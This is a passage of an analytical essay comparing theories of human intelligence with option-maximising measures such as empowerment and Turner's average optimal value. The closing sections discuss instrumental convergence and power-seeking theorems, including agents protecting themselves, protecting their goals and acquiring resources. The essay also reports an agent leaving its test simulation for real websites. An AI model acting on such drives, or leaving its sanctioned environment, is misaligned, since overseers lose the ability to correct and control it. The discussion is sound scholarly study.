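Spearman thought g was a kind of mental energy, which people have in different amounts and use for every task. Later researchers who agreed there was one underlying cause suggested mental speed, working memory or the efficiency of neurons instead. None has won general acceptance. Kovacs and Conway call the integrity of the brain's white matter a promising candidate, but it accounts for only about 10% of the variance in g.

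Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations could arise without any general ability. He supposed that the mind has a great many small, independent elements and that each test draws on a random selection of them. Say there are 10,000 elements. Number series uses 6,400 of them and vocabulary uses 4,900, so by chance they share 64% of 4,900, which is 3,136. If a score is the sum of the elements used, the correlation is

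$$\frac{3{,}136}{\sqrt{6{,}400 \times 4{,}900}} = 0.56$$

This matches the figure in the table, and the other figures match too if mental rotation uses 3,600 elements and digit span 2,500. On Spearman's account, 64% of the variance in number series comes from g, while on Thomson's, number series uses 64% of the elements.

In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) offer a third explanation, *mutualism*, and compare the mind to a lake. Clean water, plentiful plants and many kinds of fish may occur together because the parts of a lake affect one another, so no single "lake factor" is needed to explain the pattern. Abilities may also affect one another as a child grows up. A better short-term memory helps her develop better strategies, which help her use her memory more efficiently.

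In their model, each mental process $i$ stops growing at the level

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij} x_j$$

where $K_i$ is the limit it would reach alone and $M_{ij}$ is how much process $j$ helps it. They simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each. The limits averaged 3 and were independent of one another, and every $M_{ij}$ was 0.05. With that much help, a typical process reaches 12 instead of 3. If one person's limit for memory is 4 instead of 3, her memory ends up 1.14 higher and each of her other 15 processes ends up 0.19 higher. These small effects add up to correlations of about 0.5 between every pair of processes, and factor analysis finds a single factor.

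Van der Maas and colleagues also ran a version in which the processes had correlated limits, as they would if one underlying cause affected them all, but didn't help one another. It also gave correlations of about 0.5 and a single factor. In the mutualism version, however, two people may get the same high score for different reasons, one because of an exceptional memory and the other because of a talent for language.

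Kovacs and Conway's own explanation, *process overlap theory*, is closer to Thomson's, but they specify which elements matter most. Many different tests require *executive processes*, such as keeping attention on the task and holding a goal in mind, whereas verbal skills matter mainly for verbal tests and spatial skills for spatial tests. The executive processes act as a bottleneck, so someone who loses track of half the questions will do badly on both vocabulary and mental rotation, however many words she knows. If she never lost track, she would do about as well on each test as her specific skills allow.

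If that is right, tests should correlate more strongly among people who score low, and Kovacs and Conway's *What Is IQ?* (2019) reports that they do. Repeating digits backwards also correlates more strongly with g than repeating them forwards, which fits because reversing them takes more attention. Kovacs and Conway admit that "executive processes" is still a rather vague term.

### Why the correlations can't decide

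Spearman's and Thomson's explanations predict the same table of correlations, so the table can't be used to choose between them. Kovacs and Conway cite a proof by David Bartholomew and others that no statistical test can distinguish the two. Van der Maas and colleagues found that some, but not all, versions of mutualism are also statistically equivalent to ordinary factor models. Other researchers simulated data from process overlap theory, with no single process involved in every test, and a model with a strong general factor still fitted the data.

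Other kinds of evidence can help, but none has settled the matter. Damage to one part of the brain can ruin spatial ability but spare verbal ability, and damage elsewhere can do the reverse. Kovacs and Conway take this as strong evidence against a single ability that people use for everything. Van der Maas and colleagues note that Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck used the same kind of evidence against Thomson, because damage to widely shared elements should impair many abilities at once.

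Scores have also risen by very different amounts on different tests. IQ scales set the average at 100, and about 95% of people fall between 70 and 130. Average scores on tests of reasoning about patterns have risen by as much as 15 points in a generation, but those on vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only 2 or 3 points in half a century. This is hard to explain if all the tests mainly measure one ability. People who believe in g can reply that the gains were in specific abilities, which is possible but difficult to check.

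Mutualism has trouble explaining the results of training studies. Gignac and Szodorai describe a college student who practised for about 600 hours until he could repeat 106 digits, when a typical adult can repeat about seven. Such practice doesn't obviously improve other abilities, and in one study training people on digits didn't even improve their memory for letters. If abilities strengthen each other, as mutualism claims, some of the improvement should have spread. But mutualism is a model of how children develop, so training adults in a narrow skill may be a poor test of it.

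The dispute affects what g can explain. On process overlap theory, g is an index like socioeconomic status, which combines income, education and occupation. High socioeconomic status doesn't cause a person's high income, and in the same way high g would not cause a person to reason well. The reply *Getting Spearman off the skyhook* (2016) suggests a compromise in which g is the combined result of many biological differences but still works as a single trait in psychology.

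An index can still be useful. General factors from different sets of tests are practically identical if each set is varied enough, so g is not just a product of which tests researchers chose. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) return to Boring's remark for this reason in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*. If g is an index, it is useless to look for its location in the brain or for its genes.

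### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

Most psychologists agree that intelligence has many parts, whatever they think about g. The best-known classification of those parts is the *Cattell-Horn-Carroll model*, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It arranges abilities in three levels by how many kinds of task they affect.

The lowest level consists of narrow abilities, such as working out a rule from examples or understanding what one reads. Narrow abilities that correlate strongly with one another form the 17 broad abilities of the middle level. These include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), comprehension-knowledge (words and facts already learned), visual ability, working memory and processing speed. The broad abilities also correlate, typically at 0.60 to 0.65. The top level is g, although the model's supporters disagree about it. Carroll thought it was plausible,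 while Horn preferred to stop at the broad abilities.

Learning efficiency, which is how much time and effort a person needs to store new information, is just one of the 17 broad abilities. Gignac and Szodorai object to Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency because it treats one ability as the whole of intelligence. This is a little unfair to Chollet, since a person who acquires a new skill from a few examples also has to reason and remember, so his measure covers several of the broad abilities.

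### Gardner's multiple intelligences

Howard Gardner thinks this map of abilities leaves out too much. In *Frames of Mind* (1983) he argued for separate musical, bodily and personal intelligences, along with linguistic, logical-mathematical and spatial ones. He drew on studies of child prodigies, experts, people with an exceptional talent alongside serious disabilities, and the abilities that different cultures value. Paper-and-pencil tests miss a good deal even in the fields they are supposed to cover, such as whether someone can give an impromptu talk or find her way around a new town. Brain injuries that impair one ability and spare another also support his view.

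But those injuries only show that one ability can be damaged while others are spared. Such abilities can still correlate across people, just as expensive cars tend to have both good tyres and good engines, even though a puncture doesn't harm the engine. Linguistic, logical and spatial abilities do correlate, which is why Thurstone had to give up his claim that abilities are independent. Musical and bodily skill may well be more independent of the rest, but critics call these talents, and whether to call them intelligences is partly a choice about words. Neisser and colleagues add that it was not yet clear how well anyone could measure them.

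### Sternberg's practical intelligence

Sternberg divides intelligence into analytic, creative and practical parts, and says that ordinary tests mainly measure the analytic part. Test questions have one right answer and include all the information needed to find it, whereas practical problems are vague, have several acceptable solutions, and have to be noticed before anyone can solve them.

Neisser and colleagues describe Brazilian street children who had failed mathematics at school but could do the sums they needed to run their street businesses. They also describe skilled racetrack gamblers who weighed as many as seven interacting variables, and whose performance was unrelated to their IQ. Sternberg and his colleagues wrote questionnaires about *tacit knowledge*, the unspoken know-how of a job such as management. Scores on these questionnaires were largely independent of intelligence test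 scores but correlated with job performance.

Critics such as Frank Schmidt and John Hunter replied that tacit knowledge is simply knowledge of a job, which psychologists had measured for years under that name. Gignac and Szodorai's distinction between intelligence and expertise suggests a similar answer to the racetrack study, because regular gamblers have had years of practice at one task. Gottfredson also notes that people selected for high ability differ less in it, so other influences on their performance matter more. Because few people with low IQs become managers, a study of managers may find that IQ hardly matters. The examples show convincingly that test scores miss some useful abilities, but they don't show that there is a general practical intelligence that would serve a street trader equally well at the racetrack.

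### Stanovich on clever people who think badly

Keith Stanovich accepts that intelligence tests measure intelligence. In *What Intelligence Tests Miss* (2009), he complains that people expect intelligence to include rationality, which he defines as holding beliefs that fit the evidence and acting in ways that achieve one's goals.

In one of his examples, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people answer that there isn't enough information, but the answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. Most people can follow this reasoning easily but don't think to check both cases. A test that tells people exactly what to work out won't reveal this kind of failure.

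Stanovich and Richard West found that some biases, such as favouring arguments for one's own side, were almost unrelated to ability among university students. Other errors were less common among the cleverer students. Total scores on the test of rational thinking that Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak later developed correlated with cognitive ability at about 0.7. So rationality and intelligence are different, but less separate than the book's title suggests.

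Legg and Hutter's definition combines intelligence and rationality, which Stanovich separates. An agent that could work out the best action but usually doesn't will collect little reward, so it gets a low score for universal intelligence, whereas Stanovich would call it intelligent but irrational.

### Success at novel goals

Gignac and Szodorai propose that human intelligence is a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" by perceiving and thinking. They define artificial intelligence the same way, but replace perceiving and thinking with computation. They would measure both using new tasks with standard instructions and answers that experts agree on.

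The word "maximal" separates what people can do from what they usually do. Many people who score well on tests don't spend their evenings on hard problems, and the correlation between ability and how much people engage in intellectual activity is only about 0.45. The definition therefore leaves out motives, and a brilliant person who wants only a quiet life still counts as intelligent.

The word "novel" excludes achievement, which comes from studying the material, and expertise, which comes from long practice. Gignac and Szodorai fault Legg and Hutter for leaving this word out. They also reject adaptation, which is part of Wang's definition, as the mark of intelligence, because skin adapts to sunlight by tanning. Wang could answer that skin doesn't process information in the sense he means. Gignac and Szodorai concluded in 2024 that AI systems showed achievement and perhaps expertise, but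 that there was much less evidence of intelligence, since developers often trained the systems on the content of the tests. ARC-AGI-3, released later, is a fairer test by this standard because its games are unfamiliar.

Some accepted intelligence tests do not fit the requirement of novelty well. Gignac and Szodorai use a vocabulary question as an example of good scoring, but it asks for the meaning of "ambiguous", which nobody can define without having seen the word before. Four of the 17 broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model consist of acquired knowledge. Either these abilities are not part of intelligence, or novelty is not essential to it.

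The phrase about perceiving and thinking keeps social position from counting as intelligence. Without it, a rich person could meet the definition by buying a newspaper company for the first time, since that would achieve a novel goal. None of the definitions from Terman's to this one mentions the size of a person's option set or their social position. David Wechsler, who designed some of the best-known intelligence tests, came closest when he included the capacity "to deal effectively with his environment", which is easier with money, though his tests don't score wealth.

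## Whether more options are worth more

Psychologists do not consider the number of options a person has to be part of intelligence. Empowerment and causal path entropy measure something close to that number, so anyone who treats a high score as good for the agent must assume that more options are worth more. Economists who study freedom of choice have tested this assumption closely.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, introduces the problem through Jill, a new graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. In one situation, engineering is the only job open to her. In the other, she has many attractive jobs to choose from and picks engineering. Economists usually judge a choice by what the person ends up with, which makes the two situations equally good. Many people feel that the second is better, but it's hard to say what the jobs she turned down have added.

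In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) distinguishes the intrinsic value of freedom from its instrumental role. The extra jobs might matter because having a choice is good in itself, or because they give Jill a better chance of a good result.

### The counting theorem

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, were interested in the intrinsic value. They looked for a way to rank sets of options by how much freedom each set offers, and proposed three axioms:

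- *Anonymity*: any two sets with one option each offer the same freedom.
- *Strict monotonicity*: two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- *Independence*: adding the same new option to two sets, or removing the same option from both, doesn't change which set offers more freedom.

Only one ranking satisfies all three. Under that ranking, a set with more options offers more freedom, and sets of the same size tie. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this "the naive principle of simply counting".

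An example with drinks shows why. Tea alone ties with milk alone by anonymity. Independence preserves the tie when coffee is added to both, so tea and coffee tie with milk and coffee. Coffee alone also ties with juice alone, so adding milk to both shows that milk and coffee tie with milk and juice. Tea and coffee therefore tie with milk and juice, although the two pairs have no drink in common. The same steps work for any two sets of equal size. For sets of unequal size, tea and coffee beat tea alone, so adding milk to both shows that tea, coffee and milk beat tea and milk. Since all pairs tie, those three drinks beat every pair.

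Foster tests which axiom is responsible by weakening the other two. He allows an extra option to leave freedom unchanged, and he drops the part of independence about removing options. The only new rankings this permits are those that count options up to some limit, so a sixth option, for example, might add nothing. These rankings still don't depend on what the options are, so anonymity is the axiom that matters most.

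Empowerment satisfies anonymity, meaning that it does not depend on what the outcomes are. In a world without chance, it is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can bring about and tell apart, so it ranks positions exactly as counting those outcomes does. An agent that can reach only one outcome has 0 bits of empowerment, whether that outcome is a comfortable house or a prison cell.

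### Great options and dismal ones

One of Sen's examples, which Foster retells, compares a set of three options that are "great", "terrific" and "wonderful" with a set of three that are "bad", "awful" and "dismal". Everyone prefers each option in the first set to each in the second, but if freedom is measured by counting options, the two sets offer the same amount. Adding a fourth bad option to the second set would make it count as offering more freedom than the first, though all its options would still be bad.

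Sen objects to anonymity, which he calls the "Principle of No Choice" when it applies to single options. Someone whose only option is great and someone whose only option is dismal are equally unable to choose, but it doesn't follow that their opportunities are equally good. A defender of counting could fairly reply that it is meant to measure the amount of freedom, not how good anyone's life will be, but this gives up the claim that more options are worth more. Foster thinks anonymity is reasonable only when nobody can judge the quality of the options, and people's own preferences usually provide some information about that.

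Strict monotonicity is also doubtful, because it implies that even options nobody would take add value. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* argues that five plausible conditions on the value of choice can't all hold. One is that an option adds nothing if every rational person would like it less than those already available. Another is that adding an option never reduces the value of the choice.

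Conditions like these are hard to combine. Suppose two mediocre jobs offer some valuable choice because sensible people could disagree about which is better. A third job, far better than both, offers no choice by itself. If adding the mediocre jobs to the third creates no valuable choice, because nobody would take them, then all three together offer none. Adding the third job to the first two therefore removes the valuable choice they offered.

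Counting also ignores how similar the options are. Ten buses to the same suburb count as more options than one bus there and one train to the coast, though they give a traveller less variety. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, compares counting with rankings based on the range of a set of options. Empowerment partly avoids the problem, since it treats outcomes as the same if the agent can't tell them apart. But it still counts trivial differences that the agent can see, such as the number on a bus.

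### When only the best option matters

An alternative to anonymity is to rank single options by the agent's preferences. Foster combines this with a rule that if one set is at least as good as each of two others, it is at least as good as those two combined. Counting breaks this rule, because a set of five options ranks above a set of three and a set of four but may rank below their combined seven. Together with weak versions of the other axioms, Foster's rules imply that a set is worth exactly as much as its best option. If Jill knows she prefers engineering, having the other jobs as options adds nothing for her.

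This assumes that Jill makes the final choice. In *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) show how much the ranking depends on what happens next, even when comparing only two options and the choice of having both available. The table applies their cases to someone who prefers tea to coffee.

| What happens or matters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Chance picks the drink | Tea only, then both, then coffee only |
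| Chance picks, and she considers only the worst case | Tea only, then both and coffee only tied |
| She picks and cares only about the drink | Both and tea only tied, then coffee only |
| She picks later and may change her mind | Both, then tea only, then coffee only |
| Only the amount of choice matters | Both, then tea only and coffee only tied |

Counting options matches only the last row. Foster adds a case where an enemy picks from the agent's options. More options can then only hurt the agent, because the enemy will choose the worst one.

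### The value of being able to change one's mind

The fourth row is the economist David Kreps's explanation of why unused options are valuable. In 1979 he analysed people who must choose a set of options now and pick one later, without being sure what they will want by then. On his account, if Jill thinks she might come to prefer teaching, keeping that option open is worth something to her today as a kind of insurance, even if she becomes an engineer.

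Foster illustrates the idea with Kamala, a Bollywood fan who wants to watch dancing on some nights and fighting on others. The table shows how much she values three films in each mood.

| Film | Dancing mood | Fighting mood |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly dancing | 5 | −5 |
| Equal amounts | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly fighting | −3 | 3 |

If the moods are equally likely, each film by itself has an average value of 0. If she has the dancing and mixed films, she can watch the dancing film in a dancing mood and the mixed film in a fighting mood, for an average of 2.5. The dancing and fighting films together give her an average of 4. Adding the mixed film to those two gives her a third option but leaves the average at 4, because one of the others is always better.

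The benefit depends on when she finds out her mood. If she has to book before she knows, every film has an average value of 0, so having several to choose from doesn't raise the value she can expect. The mixed film may then appeal to her because it can't turn out badly. So flexibility is valuable only to an agent that will learn something before it has to commit.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed this average value of the best available option as a measure of freedom. Foster shows that it is equivalent to counting options in one special case, where every possible order of preference is equally likely and an option's value is the number of options it beats or ties with. Foster calls these assumptions unrealistic. Under them, the agent in Sen's example would be as likely to prefer the dismal job to the wonderful one as the reverse.

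### Average optimal value

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, measures power in a similar way for agents that act over many steps. His measure, the *average optimal value* of a state, is how well an agent could do from there if it acted perfectly, averaged over many possible goals. For a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the formula is

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma} \, \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}} \big[ V_R^*(s, \gamma) - R(s) \big]$$

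Each goal is a reward function $R$, which assigns a reward to every state, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the probability distribution over these goals. $V_R^*(s, \gamma)$ is the total discounted reward that a perfect agent with goal $R$ can expect from state $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the present state, because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

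In the simplest case, an agent permanently chooses one of $n$ outcomes. Suppose the rewards are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent picks the highest. On average, $n$ random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into $n + 1$ gaps of equal length, so the agent's average reward is $n/(n+1)$. This is 2/3 with two options and 3/4 with three.

Other assumptions about the rewards give very different results. The "long tail" column of the table uses an exponential distribution with an average of 1, in which most rewards are small and a few are large. Turner's theory requires rewards to have an upper limit, so it covers this case only approximately. In the "long shot" column, each option has a one in a thousand chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worthless. The last column gives every option the same reward, a single random number between 0 and 1.

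| Options | Empowerment | Evenly spread | Long tail | Long shot | Same reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.667 | 1.50 | 0.002 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 0.889 | 2.72 | 0.008 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 bits | 0.999 | 7.49 | 0.632 | 0.5 |

With evenly spread rewards, going from one option to two adds more value than going from eight to a thousand, although the second change adds about seven bits of empowerment. Empowerment tracks expected reward best with the long tail, where, once there are several options, each doubling adds 1 bit of empowerment and about 0.69 to the expected reward. With long shots, eight options are worth almost eight times as much as one, so bits greatly understate the benefit of having more.

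The two measures agree on which position is better in these three cases, but they disagree when options share the same reward. Eight distinguishable outcomes that always carry the same reward as each other give the agent 3 bits of empowerment but an expected reward of only 0.5. Two outcomes with independent, evenly spread rewards give 1 bit and an expected reward of 0.667. Empowerment therefore ranks the less useful position higher.

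Average optimal value can also handle Sen's example if the modeller chooses the right distribution of rewards. Suppose rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1 for dismal jobs and between 0.9 and 1 for great jobs. The expected best reward is then 0.075 from three dismal jobs and 0.95 from a single great one. But if every reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the three dismal jobs score 0.75 and the great one scores 0.5. Using the same distribution for every job brings back anonymity, because it treats dismal and great jobs alike. Turner's measure therefore improves on counting only to the extent that the modeller knows something about which outcomes agents are likely to want.

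### Turner's cases against empowerment

Turner argues that his measure captures control over the future better than empowerment does. His two examples are abstract diagrams, but everyday journeys show the same problems with empowerment.

The first problem is that empowerment can fail to settle on one value as the horizon grows. Imagine a bus driver who chooses between two villages on each trip and has to return to the depot before choosing again. Her empowerment is 1 bit after an odd number of steps, when she could be in either village, and 0 bits after an even number, when she is always at the depot. By contrast, if rewards are independent and evenly spread, average optimal value approaches 0.583 as the discount approaches 1, because she spends half her time at the depot and half at the better village.

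The second problem is that empowerment can be equal in two positions even when one offers more control over what happens on the way. Suppose a traveller chooses between two places for lunch and then stays at one of two inns. In the first town, her choice of lunch place determines which inn she can reach. In the second, she can reach either inn from either lunch place. Her empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon in both towns, because she has two possible locations at lunchtime and two at night. But she can choose from only two combinations of lunch place and inn in the first town, compared with four in the second. If the four places have independent rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best combination has an expected total reward of 1.23 in the first town and 1.33 in the second.

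Empowerment does not rank the worse position above the better one in either of Turner's examples. He also accepts that it could be adjusted, perhaps by measuring how much information the agent's actions carry into the whole sequence of states instead of only the last one. That would give the traveller 1 bit in the first town and 2 bits in the second. The examples therefore count against the usual formula, but a better one might avoid the problem. This adjustment would not help with outcomes that differ visibly but are equally good or bad.

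Turner's measure has a problem too, as he points out, because it assumes that the agent acts perfectly. Some way of choosing lottery tickets would win the jackpot, but it would be odd to say that anyone who can buy tickets therefore has the power to win it. Turner responds with a version that uses only the policies an agent knows how to follow. His example has five final outcomes, and to reach either of two of them the agent must find one action among an astronomical number. If each outcome's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random can expect 0.5, one that knows how to reach three of the outcomes can expect 0.75, and a perfect agent can expect 0.833. An agent can therefore raise its score just by learning, so this version no longer measures position alone.

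### When counting is good enough

The best defence of counting is that it needs so little information. Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as a way to tell promising situations from less promising ones without working out an organism's prospects in every possible future. Average optimal value requires a distribution over goals and the best policy for each of them. An animal has no such list, and neither does a programmer who wants a robot to behave sensibly before anyone has given it a task. (Empowerment can still be expensive to compute.)

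Besides the corkscrew, Salge and colleagues appeal to the widespread preference for being rich, healthy and free over being poor, sick and imprisoned. These examples are convincing, but they support a weaker principle than counting options. Someone with a corkscrew can do nearly everything she could do without it, and open bottles as well. When one set of options contains another, an agent choosing from the larger set can do at least as well, whatever its goal turns out to be. Foster notes that if every order of preference is possible, they all agree that one set is at least as good as another only when it contains the other. Counting can also compare a corkscrew with an umbrella, which containment can't, but it needs stronger assumptions to justify it.

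Those assumptions are most plausible when the agent has little idea what it will want, the outcomes don't differ much in their likely value, and the agent will learn its goal before it has to choose. Counting options also works well when some states leave far more options than others, as in the balancing tasks. A state with almost no options is bad for nearly any goal, so an agent that avoids such states will usually be right even if it can't compare the rest.

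Counting options is least reliable when the agent can't fully control which one it gets. Foster cites the economist Walter Bossert's point that Pattanaik and Xu assume nobody ends up with an undesirable option by accident. An open oven door gives a toddler more options, but most parents would think the toddler was worse off, because it could get burned by accident. Comparing options also takes time, even for a careful adult, and Foster assumes that this time is short enough to ignore.

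Counting options is also a poor way to judge their value once the goal is known. The ape in Marcus and Davis's example already knows that it prefers the grape and won't change its mind, so waiting would only leave it hungry.

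## Whether keeping options open is the same as being intelligent

Wissner-Gross claims that intelligence and maximising future options are the same thing. Keeping options open is often sensible, but so is saving money, and nobody defines intelligence as saving money. Critics can also object that options are a feature of an agent's position rather than its mind, that a capable agent has to give up options to achieve anything, and that wanting options is different from being good at getting them.

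### Two minds in one position

*A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) defines empowerment as a property of a state, so a fool and a genius with the same body in the same place have the same amount of it. Similarly, if a grandmaster takes over a beginner's chess game halfway through, the legal moves stay the same and only the likely result changes.

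One reply is to score an agent's skill at gaining empowerment instead of the amount it has. In a maze, the genius will reach the well-connected cells sooner. But this makes empowerment a goal, and the measure becomes a version of Legg and Hutter's in which empowerment is the reward in every environment. The measure is still fairly broad, since gaining options in a maze takes different skills from gaining them in a market. But two agents equally good at gaining options would get the same score even if only one could do anything useful with those options.

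Another reply is to measure what the agent does with its position. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, define the *effective empowerment* of a policy $\pi$ as

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\big[\, I(a_t; s_* \mid s_t) \,\big]$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's action in state $s_t$, and $s_*$ is the state the agent is in a random number of steps later. The average is over the states the agent actually visits. The formula has no maximum over ways of acting, so two agents in the same place can get different scores.

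Suppose a courier stands at a junction of four roads, each with one address on it. Each day she is given one of the four addresses, all equally likely, and the road she takes determines where she ends up.

| How she picks a road | Effective empowerment | Parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the right road | 2 bits | 100% |
| She picks at random | 2 bits | 25% |
| She always goes north | 0 bits | 25% |

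Effective empowerment distinguishes the good courier from the one who always goes north, but not from the one who picks at random, because a random turn determines where a courier ends up just as reliably as a deliberate one. The score also depends on the courier's errands. If every parcel were for the same address, a perfect courier would always take the same road and score 0 bits. Song and colleagues avoid this by giving their agents many different goals.

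### Effective empowerment and success at tasks

Song and colleagues tested whether effective empowerment rises and falls with an agent's average success. Their agents were language models that read descriptions of a situation and replied with actions. Counting states directly works poorly with text because the same state can be described in many ways, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate the information from records of the agents' behaviour.

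They began with a grid puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves disks between three rods. When they removed the instruction to reason before acting, success fell, and effective empowerment dropped from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi and from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid.

They then compared four models on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. On a code-hosting site, a discussion forum and a shop's administration pages, the rank correlation between effective empowerment and success was between 0.83 and 0.94. On the shop's customer pages there was no clear relationship. Song and colleagues suggest that the agents could reach the right pages but reasoned badly about prices. When they pooled all the sites, the correlation was only 0.39. One likely reason is that some sites give an agent more to influence than others, in which case the measure still partly reflects the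 agent's position.

Some agents scored well in the same way as the courier who turns at random. On the forum tasks, a model called Qwen left the simulation for real websites in 40% of its runs, which raised its effective empowerment but didn't help it complete its tasks. In a customer-service test about retail orders, where the models passed only 3% to 7% of the tasks, the smaller models had higher effective empowerment than the larger one because they made up invalid commands, which produced a variety of error messages. On airline bookings, where the models passed about 30% of the tasks, the larger models had both higher effective empowerment and more success.

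Even so, across both customer-service domains, success tended to rise with effective empowerment (a correlation of 0.71) and fall with the variety of states an agent visited (−0.71). This is some evidence for preferring empowerment to measures of variety such as causal path entropy.

In another experiment, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use the shop's administration pages. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step, and never without that memory. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. (Mutual information can't be negative, so the minus sign comes from the approximation.) The agent needed memory to log in, but logging in improved its position rather than its intelligence.

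### Options that have to be used

If intelligence is keeping options open, then checkmating an opponent, making a promise and finishing a proof all look like lapses in intelligence. Checkmate ends the game, a promise rules out whatever would break it, and someone who finishes a proof gives up the chance to spend the afternoon on another problem.

The usual reply is that the objection counts options over too short a horizon. A student who gives up her evenings to study may have more careers open to her in ten years. A finished proof can be used in other proofs, and people trust someone who keeps promises. This explains many ordinary sacrifices, but only those where finishing something leads to further options.

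If the agent on the open grid has to deliver a parcel to a corner, maximizing empowerment gives it no reason to go there, however far ahead it looks. Looking two steps ahead, it has about 1.1 bits less empowerment in the corner than in open space. Looking ten steps ahead, the difference grows to about 1.7 bits. At a very long horizon, all cells have the same empowerment.

Checkmate is a harder case because no moves follow it, so within the game the winner's empowerment is zero at every horizon. A player who maximised empowerment would rather keep shuffling her pieces in a won position than give checkmate. Someone who equates intelligence with empowerment can widen the environment to include prize money and the next game, which may explain why a professional gives checkmate anyway. Widening it doesn't explain why somebody keeps a secret promise to a dead friend. She gains no options by keeping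 it, but her other friends would hardly think her less intelligent if they found out.

The longer horizon also leaves out what the options are for. If each sacrifice is worthwhile only because it leads to more options, an agent should keep collecting options and never use them for anything else. A miser who behaves this way may be clever, but someone who eventually buys a house with her savings is no less clever.

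### Wanting options and being able to get them

A capable person may not want more options. Gignac and Szodorai's definition of intelligence as maximal capacity allows for this because it leaves out motives. Someone who equates intelligence with keeping options open could reply that people become capable only by exploring, and that exploring is a way of seeking options.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, make an ambitious argument of this kind. They start from Self-AIXI, a version of Hutter's ideal agent that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. To its rule for choosing actions they add a term that pulls its current policy, $\zeta$, towards the best policy, $\pi^*$. They then derive

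$$\text{variational empowerment} = \text{empowerment} - \sum_i D(\pi_i^* \,\|\, \zeta_i)$$

where $D$ measures how far the current policy is from the best one at step $i$. As the agent learns, $D$ shrinks to zero and variational empowerment rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the ideal agent maximises empowerment, and that it would seek power out of curiosity as well as for reward.

The equation does not support that conclusion. Suppose an agent's position gives it 2 bits of empowerment and its policy is 1.5 bits away from the best one. Learning the best policy raises its variational empowerment from 0.5 to 2 bits. In a cell where its actions make no difference, the same learning raises the figure from −1.5 to 0 bits. In both cases, learning closes the gap without moving the agent to a position with more options.

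The derivation also equates the probability that an agent took certain actions, given what happened afterwards, with the probability that the best policy would choose those actions. These are different, because we can infer from a lit lamp that somebody pressed the switch without knowing whether the best policy would press it.

Hayashi and Takahashi illustrate the drive with an agent that can enter a region where it has a lot of control or one where it has little, for the same short-term reward. They say an agent that cares only about reward might be indifferent. But Hutter's ideal agent also considers long-term reward, so it would already prefer the region with more control if that control was likely to lead to more reward. The example therefore doesn't require a separate drive for options. Hayashi and Takahashi describe their results as mainly conceptual. They assume unlimited computation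 and report no experiments.

### Options as a means to winning

A simpler account is that intelligent agents value options because options help them get what they want. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) describes an Othello program he wrote in 1980. It judged a position by adding up several features, and learned from its games how much weight to give each one. A feature that didn't help it win would end up with a weight of zero.

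The program improved greatly when Hibbard added the number of moves open to it minus the number open to its opponent. After that, nobody in his department could beat it, and its opponents often had only one or two legal moves.

Options were useful here because they helped the program win. It learned how much weight to give them from the results of its games, and would have given them no weight if they had made no difference. They can't replace the goal of winning, because an Othello game ends when neither player can move, so the feature is zero in every final position, whether the program has won or lost. Half of the feature was the opponent's lack of moves, so the program was gaining power over its opponent as well as keeping its own options open.

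Stephen Omohundro made a general argument of this kind in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). An agent can't achieve its goals if somebody destroys it, and is less likely to achieve them if somebody changes them or it runs short of resources. So agents with very different goals should all protect themselves, protect their goals and acquire resources. Bostrom developed the idea, now known as *instrumental convergence*, in 2012. Tarsney adds information and open options to the proposed examples, and suggests that most, if not all, are forms of power.

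Hibbard objects to calling these "drives" or "goals". In his framework the agent's only goal is its utility function, and it will acquire resources only when this serves that function. The argument therefore applies only to an agent that already has some other goal and can work out how to achieve it. The agent uses its intelligence to find the means to that goal, and keeping options open is one of them.

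### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues formalized instrumental convergence in theorems in 2021. Thorstad restates two of them in simplified form. Both concern an agent that collects rewards and acts perfectly in a world with finitely many states.

One theorem shows that states with more options tend to have more power, measured as average optimal value. State A has at least as many options as state B if everything the agent could do from B has a counterpart from A once the states are suitably relabelled. The other theorem shows that an action leading to more options tends to be the best one, provided the agent can't reach the same places by a different action.

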